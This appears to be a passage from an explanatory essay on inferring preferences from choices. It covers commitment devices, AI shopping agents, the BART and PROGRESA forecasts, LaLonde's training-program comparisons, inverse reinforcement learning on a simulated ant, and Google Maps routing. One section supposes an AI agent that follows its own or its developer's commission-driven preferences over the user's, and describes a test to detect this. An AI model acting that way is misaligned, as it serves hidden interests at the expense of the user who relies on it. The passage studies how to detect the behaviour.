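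Both measures miss temptation in people who don't expect it, because those people won't set a limit or pay extra for the offer. Someone might also set a limit to please the researchers.

These calculations are based on the assumption that people's plans reflect their preferences better than their scrolling does. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same assumption when they treat system 2's preferences as the real ones. This is reasonable for someone who regrets most of their evenings online, but less obviously so for someone who plans to read economics every night and has a better time watching videos.

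### When an AI chooses on someone's behalf

An AI agent that shops or books travel has to learn its user's preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares two ways to communicate them. Participants made 13 choices between gambles and also wrote a prompt describing their preferences. One AI agent received the choices and another received the prompt, and both then faced similar problems. About half the participants communicated their preferences better through choices, and a quarter did better with the prompt. The two worked equally well for the remaining quarter.

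The agent may also have its own preferences, for instance because its developer earns commissions. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) proposes a way to detect them. In its Luce Alignment Model, the agent follows the user's preferences with probability α, called compliance, and its own preferences otherwise. The agent chooses by the logit rule in both cases. Alignment is how similar the two sets of preferences are.

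Suppose an agent with 80% compliance chooses among flights A, B and C.

| Flights available | User's preferences | Agent's own preferences | Agent's actual choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60%, 30%, 10% | 10%, 30%, 60% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| A and B | 67%, 33% | 25%, 75% | 58%, 42% |

The odds of choosing A over B fall from 1.67 to 1.40 when C is removed, which couldn't happen under a single logit rule. When C is available, the agent mostly picks it when choosing for itself, so the agent's picks of A and B mainly reflect the user. Without C, the agent's own liking for B has more influence. Suleymanov proves that the odds stay constant across all menus only if the agent is perfectly aligned, fully compliant or completely autonomous.

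In a laboratory, the analyst can observe the user's choices as well as the agent's, guess α, subtract that share of the user's choices from the agent's, and check whether the rest follow a logit rule. Under a logit rule, the odds of A over B don't depend on whether C is available. With a guess of 50%, the remaining odds are 1.33 with C and 1 without it, so the guess is wrong. With 80%, they are 0.33 in both cases, and no other value of α works. The remainder also shows what the agent prefers. This test can't distinguish a perfectly aligned agent from a fully compliant one, because they would make identical choices, but a small drop in compliance could hurt the user only if the agent is not aligned.

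In the laboratory version, the standard is the user's own choices, so an agent that reproduced a user's late-night impulse purchases would appear fully compliant.

Outside the laboratory, the analyst may see only the agent's choices. Suleymanov proves that with at least four options, these choices are generally enough to recover both the user's and the agent's preferences, but not to tell which are whose. Suppose the user likes A, the agent likes C, and the agent follows the user 80% of the time. The agent would behave exactly the same way if the user liked C, the agent liked A, and the agent followed the user 20% of the time. The analyst can still measure how far apart the two sets of preferences are. To tell which set is the user's, the analyst needs either outside information, such as knowing that the user prefers A to C, or an assumption that the agent follows the user more than half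 the time.

The field version also assumes that nothing else changes the odds. But if C is a near-copy of A, such as a flight ten minutes later on the same airline, removing C would raise the odds of A over B even if the agent served the user perfectly. An analyst who saw only the agent's bookings could mistake this for a conflict of interest.

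## How inferred preferences have fared against experiments

Most estimates of preferences rest on assumptions that the original data can't test. Researchers can test these assumptions when people's circumstances later change, by comparing what people do with what the model predicted. Few such comparisons exist, and the best-known successes are less clear-cut than their reputation suggests.

### A forecast for a railway that didn't exist

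BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area, opened in the early 1970s. McFadden's team surveyed commuters beforehand and used a logit model to predict how many would take the train. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that the official forecast of BART's share of work trips was about 15%, the model's forecast was 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%.

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) gives a fuller account. The model used the choices of 771 workers who could drive, share a car or take a bus. To add BART, Train calculated its travel times and costs, and assumed that its unrecorded qualities were like those of a bus reached in the same way. The last two columns leave out the option of walking to BART and the four people who did so.

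| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, no walking to BART | Actual, no walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| BART, reached by car or bus | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The full model predicted that 12.3% would take BART, but only 6.8% did. The magazine's 2002 table matches the last two columns to the decimal for every mode, so the famous 6.3% appears to be the figure Train calculated after seeing that the model had failed for people on foot. Train was open about this step. The predicted and actual BART shares were also so close partly by luck, because only about 40 people in the sample took BART, which leaves a margin of error of about two percentage points.

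The full model still came closer than the official forecast, but the official forecast was easy to improve on. According to Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit*, Don Pickrell found in 1989 that forecasts for ten federally funded US rail projects had greatly overstated ridership.

Train looked for the cause of the error. The logit formula's restriction on how it treats similar options could explain only part of it, since two models without that restriction still overpredicted the use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit. Some of the data were also wrong, because Train's walking times to bus stops came from a plan for 1980 that included many bus lines that hadn't been built. The largest error was specific to walking to BART. Something about it put people off, but Train found no significant evidence that they minded each minute of the walk more than a minute's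 walk to a bus. The earlier choices couldn't have revealed this, because no existing option had the same drawback. McFadden concluded that the team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons".

### A school subsidy that no family in the data had received

In 1998, a Mexican program called PROGRESA began paying poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The payments averaged $55 a month, about a quarter of family income. To evaluate the program, officials randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 not to.

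Todd and Wolpin tried to predict the effect of a Mexican school subsidy using only data from families who had received no payments (*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, 2003; published in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*). In their model, couples decide each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child goes to school, works for pay or stays at home.

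Nobody in these data had been paid to attend school, so the researchers relied on differences in children's wages. Suppose a child could earn 400 pesos in one village and 300 in another, and attendance is 60% in the first and 65% in the second. If the families are otherwise alike, a subsidy of 100 pesos in the first village should raise attendance there to 65%, because school would then cost families 300 pesos in both places. This prediction assumes that a peso of subsidy matters as much to families as a peso of lost wages, and that an extra peso is worth about the same to them at slightly different incomes.

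For girls aged 12 to 15 in the treatment villages, the model predicted that the subsidy would raise attendance by 10.1 percentage points, and estimates from the experiment ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. The model predicted a similar effect for boys, but the experiment found smaller effects that were mostly indistinguishable from zero. The model did worst for children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It overpredicted their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

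Chance could explain part of both the success and the failure. The treated group contained 223 girls and 262 boys of these ages, so each attendance rate has a margin of error of at least five percentage points. The analysis also covered only families without land. When Todd and Wolpin included families with land, the experimental effect for boys was about as large as for girls.

Two other facts call for caution about the good result. For older children, the model's predictions were usually a few points too low without payments and almost exactly right with them, so the model's predictions imply a larger effect of the subsidy on attendance than the comparison suggests. The forecast was also made after the program's effects had been studied, in a 2000 analysis that Todd co-wrote. That doesn't mean the researchers adjusted the model to fit, but a forecast registered before the experiment would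 have been stronger evidence.

Todd and Wolpin also describe two earlier tests. In 1982, a firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise found that a structural model fitted to earlier data predicted the response better than a simpler statistical model did. In 1997, Michael Keane and Wolpin used young men's choices of occupation to predict their choices later in life, with more mixed results. Their structural model was more accurate than a non-structural model for white-collar work but less accurate for blue-collar work.

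### Job training without a control group

An analyst without an experiment must first correct for the reasons people end up in different circumstances. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), Robert LaLonde tested how well economists could do this. The National Supported Work program offered people with poor job prospects 9 to 18 months of guaranteed work and chose participants at random from qualified applicants. It raised women's annual earnings by $851 and men's by $886.

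LaLonde then replaced the randomized control group with people from national surveys and applied standard methods. The table shows the effect on women's earnings in 1979, estimated using one of these surveys.

| Method | Randomized controls | 11,132 women from a survey |
|---|---|---|
| Compare earnings in 1979 | $851 | −$3,363 |
| Compare growth in earnings since 1975 | $833 | $3,578 |
| Adjust for 1975 earnings and all recorded characteristics | $854 | $536 |

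The first method fails because the women in the survey already earned much more than the applicants before the program. The second fails because the applicants' earnings were temporarily low in 1975. Over the next four years, the randomized controls' earnings rose by $2,942 without the program, while those of the women in the survey rose by only $233. Comparing growth therefore attributes to the program a recovery that would have happened anyway.

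LaLonde also tried models of the decision to participate. These closely resemble the choice models used to infer preferences, because they allow unrecorded reasons for joining to be related to unrecorded influences on earnings. Their estimates were somewhat closer to the experimental results but still varied widely.

*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reviews the replies. In 1989, James Heckman and Joseph Hotz proposed tests to rule out the worst methods, but several methods with conflicting results could pass. Ten years later, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record. They matched the trainees in it with similar people in the surveys and got close to the experimental result.

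Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, including recent ones based on machine learning. When they drew the comparison group from one survey and trimmed it to resemble the trainees, the estimates clustered around the experimental benchmark of $1,911. When they used the other survey, the benchmark after trimming was $306 and every estimate was negative, although the margins of error were large.

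Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. Training couldn't have changed what people earned in 1975, before it started. The randomized comparison correctly found almost no effect, but every method that used the surveys found a large negative one, even with the survey that had produced the right estimate for later earnings. They conclude that the earlier successes may have given researchers a "false sense of confidence". Without an experiment, an analyst would have seen only that the methods agreed with each other.

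### What the economists disagree about

In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that empirical economics had become more credible because researchers had adopted better designs, such as experiments and natural events that work like them. In their view, a study is credible when it shows why some people faced one situation and similar people faced another. Keane replied that such studies also depend on assumptions about behavior, even when researchers don't state them. Heckman and Urzua added that researchers who use an instrument often answer a narrower question than a policymaker asked, because they measure the response of only the people the instrument happened to affect.

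Both sides accept that interpreting data requires assumptions, but they disagree about which assumptions are easier to believe and how much a reliable answer to a narrow question is worth. An economist can investigate how a lottery assigned its places, and can often test whether the winners and losers were alike beforehand. It is much harder to investigate whether a family gives a peso of subsidy the same weight as a peso of wages.

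LaLonde's results support Angrist and Pischke's insistence on research design. Without randomization, regression adjustments and models of the decision to participate both failed to reproduce the experimental results. But this doesn't show that structural models fail when they have good data, and it doesn't help predict the effects of a different training program.

The Mexican study bears more directly on that second problem. The experiment measured only one schedule of payments, so it could not show by itself how other designs would perform. Using the model, Todd and Wolpin estimated that moving all the money to the sixth grade and above would increase the gain in schooling by about 25% at the same cost. They also predicted that a large grant with no attendance requirement would achieve only about a fifth of the original gain, at a far higher cost. The experiment did not test these estimates,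 so they are less secure than the prediction for girls, and the model's failure for boys is a reason not to treat them as measurements.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, used the experiment to estimate a structural model instead of reserving it for a test. An earlier version of their model let a subsidy affect schooling differently from a child's wages. Todd and Wolpin had to rule out such a difference because they used no data on subsidized families. However, once the experiment is used for estimation, it can no longer serve as an independent check on the model.

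### Rewards for an ant with two broken legs

Machine-learning researchers can run a cleaner test, because in a simulation they know the true reward. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forward, then inferred a reward from its movements. They then disabled and shrank two of its legs and retrained it with the inferred reward. The old way of running no longer worked, so the ant could succeed only if the reward captured the goal of moving forward.

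| What guided the ant with two disabled legs | Score under the true reward |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| An inferred reward that depended only on the state | 130.3 |
| A copy of the healthy ant's behavior | −58.8 |

The state-only reward produced a new gait, in which the ant turned to face forward and crawled with its hind legs. When Fu and colleagues let the reward depend on actions as well, the ant didn't move forward. A reward that depends on actions can absorb reward shaping, so it gives credit for the movements that used to work instead of the progress they produced.

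Even the successful reward achieved only 41% of the score possible with the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also lower the score when the body stays the same. On another simulated running task, the restricted reward led to a score of 892, compared with 1,840 for an unrestricted reward and 1,811 for the expert.

Later attempts raise doubts about the method's reliability. *f-IRL* (2020) reran it on the disabled ant and couldn't match the reported performance. On a similar crawling task in *oIRL* (2020), the method scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant with legs twice as long.

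These experiments measure whether an algorithm can recover a goal that researchers gave to a simulated expert, not whether it can recover the goals of real people. People may be mistaken about where their actions lead, and researchers have no known rewards to check the algorithm's inferences against.

### What the Google Maps result measures

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by contrast, studied an enormous number of real people but had no true reward to compare against. The researchers trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million others from the same two-week period. They counted a prediction as correct if the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveler took.

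For driving, this happened for 49.6% of trips, up from 42.8% under a hand-tuned formula based on travel time. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in fewer cities, the figure rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The reported gains of 16% and 24% are relative to the starting figures. They measure agreement with what travelers did, and the study doesn't report whether travelers who received the new routes were happier with them.

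The trips also came from people using the app's navigation. Some of them may have taken a road because the app recommended it, in which case the reward partly reflects the app's earlier recommendations. An experiment that randomized which of two good routes appeared first could measure this effect.

Another problem is that much of the improvement came from giving each road segment its own reward, which helps predict routes without explaining what people like about the roads. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, the hand-tuned formula matched 42.7% of driving routes. A neural network that scored roads by recorded features, such as distance and surface, matched 46.3%. Adding the separate rewards for each segment raised this to 50.3%.

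In one case, the map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, though the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for it. This fixed the recommendation by offsetting the map's error, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer gated roads. If the owner started locking the gate, the model would keep recommending the road until someone corrected the map. The researchers acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

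### Why a correct forecast may not settle the reward

A successful forecast can't separate observationally equivalent rewards if they also agree about the new conditions.

The earlier example with two states shows how this can mislead. All four of its reward functions predict that 61% of people will move out of state 1 once they can no longer leave state 2. Suppose a researcher has the wrong one, which assumes that staying put pays nothing. The researcher predicts 61%, runs the experiment and finds 61%. By Bayes' rule,

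odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of the result under one reward / chance under the other).

The fraction is 1, so a perfect forecast leaves the odds between the true and the wrong reward exactly where they were.

Suppose the researcher instead tests what happens when "move" stops working in state 1. The true reward implies that half of people will choose to stay, while the wrong one implies that about 1 in 8,000 will. Seeing a single person stay therefore shifts the odds toward the true reward by a factor of about 4,000.

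The Mexican subsidy resembles the first test. It added a known payment to one action, and rewards that differ only by shaping give the same prediction after such a change. The experiment still tested other parts of the model, including how families weigh money against schooling. A policy that let children advance without repeating grades would test more, because it would change which grade a child reaches after a year of school.

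In Google's case, even a complete record of trips would leave some rewards indistinguishable. For example, adding 5 to the reward for every road into a town center and subtracting 5 from every road out of it doesn't change the best route between any two places. A route that passes through the center gains 5 and loses 5, and every route that ends there gains the same 5. So we can't tell from the trips how much people like being in the center. This is a problem for an app that recommends places to go, though not for one that recommends routes.

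Before BART opened, two explanations fitted the data equally well, one in which people treated walking to a train like walking to a bus and one in which they didn't. After it opened, researchers could tell the two apart from the part of the forecast that failed. The ant test was informative for a similar reason. Disabling the legs changed what each movement accomplished, so the competing rewards then led to different behavior.

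Researchers can look for such tests in advance by working out what each reward that still fits the observed behavior predicts under several possible changes in conditions, then trying the change for which the predictions differ most. They must still assume something about how the person plans, because no change in conditions can rule out the reversed pair that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which the person has the opposite reward and plans to minimize it.
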